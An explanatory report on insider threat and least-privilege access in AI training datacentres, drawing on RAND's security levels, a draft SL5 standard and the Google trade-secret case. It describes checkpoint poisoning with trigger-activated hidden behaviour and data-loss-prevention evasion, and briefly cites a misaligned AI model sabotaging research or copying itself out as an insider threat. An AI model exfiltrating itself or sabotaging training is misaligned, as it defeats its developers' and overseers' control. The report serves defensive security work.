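# Insider threat and least-privilege access control in AI training datacentres

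## Training clusters, the people who can reach them, and the principle of least privilege

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, in datacentres that hold thousands of specialised chips. Training takes months and produces files containing the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone with a copy of these files can run and alter the model. Fences, locks and encryption keep strangers away from the files, but technicians, engineers, researchers and automated programs have to work on the same machines every day. Insider threat is the danger that one of them misuses this access, or that an outsider takes it over. The classic rule for containing that danger is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

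The principle of least privilege is simple and about fifty years old, but it is awkward to apply in a training cluster. Parts fail often, several companies may run the machines together, and one stalled server can leave all the others idle, so operators have a strong reason to grant broad access and leave it in place.

### From the building to the chip

A training cluster consists of accelerators (the chips that do the calculations, usually graphics processors, or GPUs), storage, a network and the control software that coordinates them. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five components of an AI datacentre: computing hardware, data storage, network, power and cooling. Power and cooling also matter to security. Operators of large sites use facility-management software to find racks with spare capacity and work out how much power each server needs. If this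 software can also switch equipment on or off, someone with the right account could interrupt a training run without touching a server.

The halls hold rows of racks, and the racks hold servers, or nodes, often with eight accelerators each. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes in unusual detail a working cluster that Lablup, the cluster-management software company that published the paper, helped to run between August and December 2025. The cluster had 63 nodes and 504 Nvidia accelerators. Sixty nodes trained a language model with 102 billion parameters, or weights, and three were spares. Frontier clusters use much the same kinds of parts but are far larger. *MCCL* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies competing to build single clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators.

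Lablup's cluster had three physically separate networks. The nodes used the fastest to combine their results at every training step. A second connected them to storage, and a third carried management traffic. In most datacentres the management network also connects to each server's baseboard management controller, a small second computer that stays on when the server is off. An administrator can use it to cut the power, watch the screen output or replace the firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system starts. An intruder with the same access can bypass any protection the operating system offers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* therefore recommends that operators treat the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems that give an intruder control of everything else if compromised, and that they isolate it and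 harden every path to the controllers.

People usually submit jobs to a scheduler rather than logging in to an accelerator directly. The scheduler is the program that decides when and on which nodes each job runs. In Lablup's cluster, it either reserves all the nodes a job needs at once or queues the whole request, because a 60-node job cannot start on 59 nodes. The scheduler runs users' code on the machines that hold the weights, so permission to submit a job can amount to permission to access the weights.

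### Two terabytes, many times over

The size of the target follows from simple arithmetic. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model of one trillion parameters takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

Models of this size exist: Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one with a trillion parameters. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), so it is larger than the weights alone. The cluster writes one at intervals so that a breakdown loses hours of work rather than the whole run. SNIA (2026), a storage-industry association, lists the contents as parameters, optimizer state, random-number generator state and some metadata. The optimizer state often takes the most room. In a common set-up it includes three four-byte numbers for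 every weight: two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight. With the two-byte weight itself, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the trillion-parameter model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, puts such a checkpoint at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state, while slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB for the same benchmark. These figures make the checkpoint seven to nine times as large as the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model can leave the optimizer state behind, because it is useful mainly for continuing the training.

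Training also produces many copies of the weights. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints over 55 days, for most of that time one every two and a quarter hours. Each node wrote about 20 GB per checkpoint, or 1.2 TB across 60 nodes. Storage use grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly from checkpoints, which is enough space for about 400 of them. Larger clusters break down more often, so they need to save more often. MLCommons calculates, from failure rates and a rule of thumb about acceptable losses, that 100,000 accelerators would need a checkpoint every minute and a half. An access rule that protects the weights has to cover all of these checkpoints, including old ones that nobody has looked at for a month.

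RAND (2024), the American research organisation, assumes in its study of weight security that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is plausible at the exits of a datacentre, where links are slow enough for a 2 TB transfer to stand out, but not inside it, where bursts of that size are part of normal work. When a training session started, Lablup's nodes together read from storage at about 230 gigabytes per second, fast enough to read 2 TB in about nine seconds.

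### What an intruder stands to gain

Weights are worth stealing because they contain most of what the developer paid for. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but using a stolen model still takes far fewer resources than rebuilding it, which would require computing power, data and the research behind the training method. A rival with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture, which it might be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

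A developer's lead depends on more than its model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five Security Levels, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also want to protect research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. RAND accepts that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away, and no limit on copying files will stop that. RAND concentrates on weights partly for practical reasons. More people need to know the architecture than need to read the weights, and training data often come from public or commercial sources that the developer does not control. Strict access control over weights therefore protects the part of the lead that is easiest to protect and that a thief can use at once.

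A stolen model is also dangerous because the thief can get around the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and monitor how customers use them. A thief escapes the monitoring and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour the developer suppressed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such actors would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

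Thiergart and colleagues write their standard mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. They expect states to want such a laboratory's models for themselves or to want to keep rivals from having them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's tasks. The leaders ranked a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories. The ranking reflects what these leaders worry about and doesn't measure how often states attempt theft or sabotage.

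An insider can also sabotage a model without copying it. When a training run fails, the cluster loads the last checkpoint and continues from there, and Lablup logged 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days, about three a day. Someone who can write to the checkpoint store could alter a file so that the next restart loads the change into the model. Crude damage would probably show up at once in the training statistics, but a hidden behaviour that only a certain phrase triggers would take more skill to insert and might last until release. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this "checkpoint poisoning" with weight theft and the manipulation of training data as incidents for which operators need prepared responses.

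A saboteur could also slow a cluster down, and its ordinary faults would help hide the sabotage. Wu and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, found that 59 per cent of large jobs in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs suffered from components that had become slow without failing outright, with an average delay of about a third. Such faults often raise no error code, so a deliberate slowdown of one node would at first look like another faulty chip.

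Misuse of computing time is usually the mildest of these harms, because the insider runs private jobs on the employer's accelerators but leaves the weights and the training run alone. It is more serious if the private job runs the developer's own model without safeguards or monitoring. How easily the misuse goes unnoticed depends on how busy the cluster is. Lablup's accelerators were more than 99 per cent busy during stable training, which left almost no idle capacity, whereas a study of Microsoft's GPU clusters that Lablup cites found a median utilisation of about 52 per cent.

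These harms depend on different permissions. A thief must be able to read the weights and copy them out of the cluster, a saboteur needs write access to a checkpoint, the code or the data, and someone who wants free computing time needs only permission to submit jobs. An account with one of these permissions does not necessarily need the others.

### Who needs to get in

People often need access to a training cluster because something has broken. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Lablup's much smaller cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, and at one point someone had to replace a GPU that its server no longer recognised. The table lists who typically does such work and what else they could reach with the same access. A colocation operator, in the third row, rents out space, power and cooling for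 other companies' servers.

| Who | What the work requires | What the same access could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre technicians | Entry to the halls; hands on servers, drives and cables | Drives with checkpoints on them; ports for a hostile device; the power switch |
| Vendors' engineers | Occasional visits or remote sessions for diagnosis, firmware and spare parts | Firmware and management controllers |
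| Staff of the cloud or colocation operator | Control of the building, power and network, and in a cloud also of the software under the customer's own | Everything that the customer's software has to trust |
| Infrastructure administrators | High privileges on servers, storage, scheduler and accounts | Nearly everything, often including the access logs |
| Researchers | The right to submit jobs, change training code and load checkpoints | The weights, directly or through a job |
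| Automated accounts | The right to start, stop and restart jobs and to write checkpoints | The training run, at any hour and with nobody watching |
| AI agents | The right to write and run code and launch experiments | Whatever the account they run under can reach |

Many of these people do not work for the developer. Five organisations ran Lablup's cluster together: SK Telecom operated the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, Nvidia supplied the hardware and VAST Data supplied the storage. However carefully one company vets its own staff, that vetting does not cover people at the other four.

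Programs have some of the widest permissions. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an in-house tool that looks for faults around the clock and submits, ends and restarts training jobs without waiting for a human. In Lablup's data, automatic restarts cut the median downtime from 3.3 hours to 1.9, though over only twelve episodes. Anyone who takes over the account such a program uses gains the same control over the training run.

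AI agents, models that carry out tasks by writing and running code, are the newest group with access to training clusters. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as "a distinct form of insider threat". In their draft, they propose that models run experiments in confined environments away from the weights. They do not yet include measures specific to misaligned models because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models.

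### How an insider arises

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access who misuses it, who acts under deception or coercion, or whose account someone else has taken over. This definition is based on access and doesn't depend on motive. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as quoted by Lee, similarly refers to an insider's "authorized access or understanding" of an organisation. Including "understanding" extends the term to people who no longer have access but still know how the organisation works.

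The most obvious insider threat is a malicious employee who sells a checkpoint, takes it to a new employer or damages a run out of anger. A negligent employee means no harm but may, for example, copy a checkpoint to a poorly protected folder to finish a test before the weekend. Others can also recruit or coerce a loyal employee through money, threats or pressure on relatives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors could misuse, copy out or maliciously modify models in collaboration with foreign governments or criminal organisations. An outsider can also use a stolen account to work under the name of an employee who has done nothing wrong.

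The distinction matters because the same control works differently against each type of threat. Background checks may help against malice but do nothing about a stolen password. A stronger login stops someone using a stolen password, but not a bribed administrator who logs in with valid credentials. In all four cases, the damage is limited to what the account can do, unless the attacker finds a way to expand its permissions.

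### Least privilege and its relatives

In 1974 Jerome Saltzer described the security mechanisms of Multics, an early computer system for many simultaneous users, and listed five design principles he saw in it, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. A year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they wrote that the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of their eight principles address this problem directly.

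Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege in question. Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and the launch of a nuclear weapon. In a datacentre, this takes the form of two-person approval, in which the system refuses a sensitive action until two authorised people have agreed to it.

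Saltzer and Schroeder cite the military rule of need-to-know as an example of least privilege. Under that rule, rank or clearance does not entitle anyone to a document that their task does not require. Thiergart and colleagues say that systems need direct access to model weights for training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). They would confine those systems to weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network where only tested and signed code may run. Most other people who use a model do not need its weights, because they can send it questions through an interface without receiving the file. To guard against sabotage, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* would let only authorised users start or modify a training run.

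An access check has to cover who could gain permission to open a file as well as who can open it today. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user can read the file, if not, whether the user can change the list of people who may read it, and if not, whether the user can change who controls that list. An infrastructure administrator may have no right to read checkpoints but still be able to grant that right to anyone. For purposes of insider risk, this administrator has access to the weights.

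Least privilege also limits how long access lasts. Standing access stays on whether or not anyone is using it. Time-limited access, also called just-in-time access, is granted to a person for a stated task and expires automatically. The Unix command *sudo* does something similar on a single machine when it gives a user administrator rights for one command. Suppose an administrator needs the checkpoint store ten times a year for two hours each. Standing access leaves it open to her account for 8,760 hours a year, and time-limited access for 20, or about 0.2 per cent of the year. Outside those 20 hours, a thief who has her password can't open the store without also being able to request access in her name. Time limits protect less against the administrator herself, since she can wait for a genuine task or invent one, so it is worth requiring a second person to approve her requests.

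Time limits on access are harder to keep when programs hold the credentials. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for cluster platforms, calls for short-lived credentials for workloads and nodes inside the cluster, but still requires support for long-lived ones where outside services need them. Credentials that expire in the middle of a job are also a problem. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that letting a user finish after the owner has withdrawn permission may be unacceptable, but that cutting the user off immediately may cause severe disruption. In a training run that lasts for months, that disruption could idle thousands of accelerators.

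Narrow access can also slow repairs. When Lablup's cluster first scaled up to 60 nodes, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of minutes. No team could find the cause from its own layer of the system. The five organisations found it by comparing measurements from the application, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline, and cut the loading time to under eight minutes. This is a fair argument against isolating every team from the others, but a weaker one for broad access to the weights, because the teams solved the problem by sharing performance data.

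## Threat models and expert judgement on insiders and states

How tightly an operator should restrict access depends on who might attack. A rule that stops a technician with a grudge may do little against an intelligence service that can bribe the technician, copy his badge or get its own recruit hired. Direct evidence about such services is scarce. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Public threat models for AI developers are therefore based largely on what specialists believe attackers can do.

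Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, and sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. Each of its five Security Levels describes the protection needed against one of those classes.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security agencies, six from the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only two specialised in insider threats.

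The researchers collected possible attack vectors from these interviews and from published sources. They kept a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops. RAND describes each final score as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave only ranges or comments. The researchers discarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

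The five classes, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC), have rough upper limits on staff, time and money.

| Class | Typical members | People and time for one operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
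| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

Insiders fit awkwardly into this scale. RAND puts them in OC3 with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly. The staff and budget given for OC3 describe a criminal group. An insider, such as a senior member of the research team, has far less money and skill but starts with access that the group lacks. Each class also has all the capacities of the classes below it, so an employee working for a foreign intelligence service belongs to an OC4 or OC5 operation. Protection against OC3 covers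 an employee only when she acts for herself or for criminals.

### Routes through people and buildings

The next table gives RAND's scores for the routes that depend most on people or physical access. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

| Route | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
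|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the organisation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
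| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking hardware's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Bribery and extortion are much more feasible at OC3 than at OC2. The experts gave a criminal group with $1 million the same chance of buying or forcing an employee's help as an ordinary state operation. Placing a candidate in a job looks feasible only for states, presumably because the recruit has to get hired and then work long enough to gain useful access. Planting a device is the only route here that scores above 1 for amateurs. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into.

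RAND asked the experts to assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, so the scores do not estimate how easily someone could steal weights from a well-defended training cluster. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Bribing an employee for one useful login is therefore a success even if the theft later fails. Each score also represents the member of the class best placed to carry out that attack. At OC3, the 3 for direct physical access may reflect employees who already have a badge, while the 4 for bribery probably reflects syndicates. Neither score measures how often employees turn against their employer.

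A low score is also less reassuring than it looks. RAND describes vectors that score 1 as likely infeasible, and the score decides which defences belong in which level: a measure enters at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the matching vector. But a score of 1 allows for a 20 per cent chance per operation. If five independent operations each had that chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

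1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Real attempts are not independent, because a developer that catches one usually tightens its defences. But an attacker class with many members may still succeed by a method that looks unworkable for any one of them, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall odds of success.

### Insiders in the five Security Levels

RAND lists least privilege and access logs among the measures for SL1, its lowest security level. At SL2, the developer also keeps weights only on servers, logs sensitive actions and tracks copies of the weights. SL2 still does not aim to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still be vulnerable to theft by its own administrators.

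At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside. RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights and having the rest work through software that makes copying difficult. It also calls for approval by more than one person, automated anomaly detection and an insider-threat programme. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors. At SL5, nobody enters the most sensitive areas unsupervised, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of them. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, so that one corrupt employee or unknown software flaw does not compromise them all.

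RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed on how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could be secure only if that number were cut to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces would ease the conflict, because researchers who use a model only through them would not count as having access to the weights. This would do more to reduce access among researchers than among the administrators who run the interfaces.

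### Knowledge that staff carry home

None of these measures stops an engineer from describing a training method to a friend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the 2024 framework to this problem. The report uses "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper, more capable or easier to deploy. A better way to select training data is one example.

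For their main evidence, the researchers asked 20 experts to rate attacks and defences. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The researchers list 44 attack vectors, most of which come from the 2024 report. Six are new: coaxing information out of staff in conversation, former employees, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights.

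Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts worried most about human sources and rated these threats as highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores, bribery was beyond the capability of OC1 and OC2. This difference does not show that the danger grew, because the newer list includes careless talk and departing employees, which take an attacker almost no resources to exploit, and because the experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale.

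A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leave them, but an insight may be in code, a slide deck, a chat message and several people's memories at once. Workshop participants pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. People who need an insight for their jobs still know it when they leave work, so the employer can only control how much each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle.

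Suppose a new training method has four parts and 40 people work on it. If all 40 know the whole method, a spy needs to recruit only one of them. If each part is known to a separate group of ten, one recruit can give away only a quarter of the method, and the spy needs a source in every group to get all of it. This protection fails if a shared folder contains all four parts, or if a manager or an AI coding assistant has access to them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such assistants as a growing risk, because one with access to the whole codebase may show users material from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

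The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) separate compartments increasingly strictly. ISL2 relies on an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who belongs to each compartment. ISL4 uses encryption and the operating system to separate compartments, so that even a privileged user in one compartment cannot read files in another. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

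Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no price for the upper levels, but they describe how these would affect a research organisation. At ISL4, staff would work in shielded rooms without wireless internet or outside devices, and could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The employer would restrict foreign travel, review staff publications, search staff as they leave and require them to report certain relationships. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. ISL5 would end remote work on protected insights and could require on-site living quarters, staff with clearances or an equivalent check, and separate suppliers for separate compartments. Some of the buildings and vetting programmes would take years to set up.

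The greatest harm may be to research, since new methods often come from combining ideas from different teams and ISL5 forbids anyone to belong to two top compartments. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered the physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the measures were necessary or worth the money. Few disputed that the strictest levels would be expensive, but the experts disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

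### A draft standard and a list of priorities

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an adversary at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. A small core team leads about 100 technical contributors from AI companies, government and datacentre operators, and a second group of security executives advises on direction. The draft thanks, among others, Jason Clinton, deputy head of security at Anthropic; Dane Stuckey, head of security at OpenAI; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

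The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not propose that they all operate at SL5 from then on. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Published in March 2026 as preliminary draft 0.1, it is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and has no legal force. Thiergart and colleagues leave several major questions open, including whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help.

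Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities for AI security more broadly. They interviewed senior experts to draw up a list of tasks, and 14 participants then scored them at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how difficult each task would be. The researchers combined importance, difficulty and the amount of existing work into a score for cost-effectiveness.

The rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness differ considerably. Deterrence ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, permission rules for AI agents, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from a machine's own administrators while it is processed. Deterrence did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where an online library of security resources ranked first. Government-supported background checks for sensitive staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness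 and outside the top ten for importance. Their low ranking is surprising given the concern about insiders among RAND's experts, but participants were ranking new tasks for the whole field and may have thought that companies could handle much of the insider problem themselves.

The authors' commercial interests bear on some of these results. Three work for Irregular, a security-assessment company, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and audit methods ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents, and several other recommendations concern such monitoring. Gekker and colleagues report that RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosure of these interests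 and asked them to look for bias. The conflict matters most for the rankings of testing, auditing and agent oversight. It matters less for deterrence because neither company sells it.

### What specialists can know without incident data

The experts' claims are best supported when they say that an attack route exists. RAND found real cases for the vast majority of its 38 attack vectors, though usually against targets other than AI developers. The experts can also judge which defences would block a route. They agreed closely on the measures for SL1 and SL2, where ordinary companies have decades of experience, and much less on those for SL4 and SL5.

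The probabilities are weaker evidence. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may reflect the views of a few people. Opinions on human intelligence and physical access also varied widely, which the published scores do not show. Without a record of attempts and outcomes, nobody can check whether attacks that received a 4 succeed 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The order is easier to defend than the percentages, so it is reasonable to conclude that bribing an employee is easier than breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, but not that a bribe works twice as often.

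Secrecy probably makes outsiders underestimate what states can do, because the most successful operations are the least likely to become known. Experts from intelligence agencies can partly correct for this, but readers cannot check what those experts know. Security specialists, however, may overestimate threats, because they spend their careers looking for them and some sell protection.

The four documents also share many contributors, which is hard to avoid in a small field but makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sella Nevo led the 2024 RAND report and co-wrote both the 2026 RAND report and the priorities paper. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, co-wrote the 2024 report and the priorities paper. Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, both former heads of security at Google businesses, contributed to the 2024 report, the SL5 Standard and the priorities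 paper.

### Can a private company withstand a state?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

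Pessimists can point to the breaches RAND lists at US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. The introduction to the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* attributes such failures to complexity: a computer system has millions of components, its owners have never heard of around 98 per cent of them, and a great many could undo its security. These breaches show that money and secrecy do not guarantee safety, but they cannot show how often a good defence fails, because operations that a target defeats rarely become public.

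Companies also have weak reasons to pay for such a defence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and loses ground to competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. He thinks that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. He proposes small prototypes, followed by government-owned datacentres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Private companies would help run these datacentres but would not have to defend them against a state alone.

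The case for optimism depends on isolation and time. RAND left measures that need new research out of its SL5 list, so much of the remaining work is engineering. RAND's hardest unsolved problem was protecting a model that customers use over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this problem by designing for training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. A company that sells access to the same model must still keep a copy that customers' requests can reach.

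The evidence supports the pessimists' view that a company could not reach SL5 alone today, but leaves open whether companies and governments together could do so by 2028 or 2029. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. The lower levels would still be useful if SL5 proved out of reach, because even the most capable states can run only a few such operations at once, while criminals, disgruntled employees and routine state operations are far more numerous.

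### Does protecting weights pay when rivals are months behind?

Protection loses its purpose once a developer publishes the weights, as RAND acknowledges. It also loses value, more slowly, as others catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continued and nothing else changed, a model that took $100 million of computing to train would, after *t* months, take

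$100 million × (1/2)^(*t*/8),

or about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two. A thief who waits can get the same capability more cheaply and legally.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of how fast a rival can close the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, by public accounts, its V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the company's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so catching up without theft was possible only for a well-funded company.

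Strict security can also slow research enough to erode the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and faces a 20 per cent chance each year of a theft that would wipe out its lead. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months a year. Security that prevented the theft but slowed research by 10 per cent would lose the same amount of time, 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months. With a three-month lead, a slowdown of 5 per cent would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a shrinking lead weakens the commercial case for the most disruptive controls much more than the case for controls that cause little delay, such as time-limited access.

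This calculation leaves out the harm a theft does to everyone else. If a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, keeping it solely in its developer's hands for six months may give others time to prepare, but the developer earns little from that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether society gains when algorithmic insights spread, a question they call highly contested. The answer may differ between a technique that improves medical reasoning and one that makes weapons easier to build.

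A lead of a few months may also come to matter more. Thiergart and colleagues expect models that automate AI research to speed up the development of their successors, in which case a short lead could grow instead of shrinking. Lasting access is also worse than a single theft, because an administrator with standing access to the checkpoint store can copy each new model as it appears, so the age of the last stolen copy hardly matters. Sabotage does not depend on the lead, since a rival that already has an equally good model can still gain by corrupting a training run.

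## Court cases and incident reports

The experts' scores are estimates of what attackers could do. Evidence of what insiders have done comes mainly from a few cases in which investigators reconstructed someone's actions from logs, devices and emails. Accounts of these cases carry different weight, because an indictment contains allegations, a verdict records what a jury found proven, and a company's statement comes from an interested party. Few of the cases took place on a frontier training cluster, but all began with access that an employer or developer had granted, and in two the employer had meant to withdraw it.

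### Secrets of Google's training clusters

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs accelerators in its datacentres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported. Google restricted the most sensitive of this information to employees whose duties related to it, which is a form of least privilege. Ding's duties did relate to it, so the restriction did not exclude him.

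Prosecutors alleged that a former Google engineer copied more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one training cluster. The charges did not concern model weights. After the trial, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the copied material at more than 2,000 pages, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 confidential files at trial.

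Ding allegedly pasted material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Google logged employees' uploads and had a data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers for sensitive material leaving the company. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the department as saying that the conversion evaded this system. Such systems often recognise a protected file by a label or digital fingerprint, which pasted text loses. The logs still recorded the transfers, but nobody at Google seems to have examined them closely at the time.

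The volume of data was also tiny by the standards of a training cluster. At 100 kilobytes each, the 2,000 pages would total 0.2 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the 2 terabytes that the weights of a trillion-parameter model occupy. A cap on how much data can leave the network in a given time would not have stopped them, even if Google had set it low enough to stop a theft of weights.

Google first confronted Ding after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his ties to two Chinese companies. Google left his network access in place for another three weeks. He resigned on 26 December, and around 29 December Google learned that he had pitched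 a start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was more than 19 months old.

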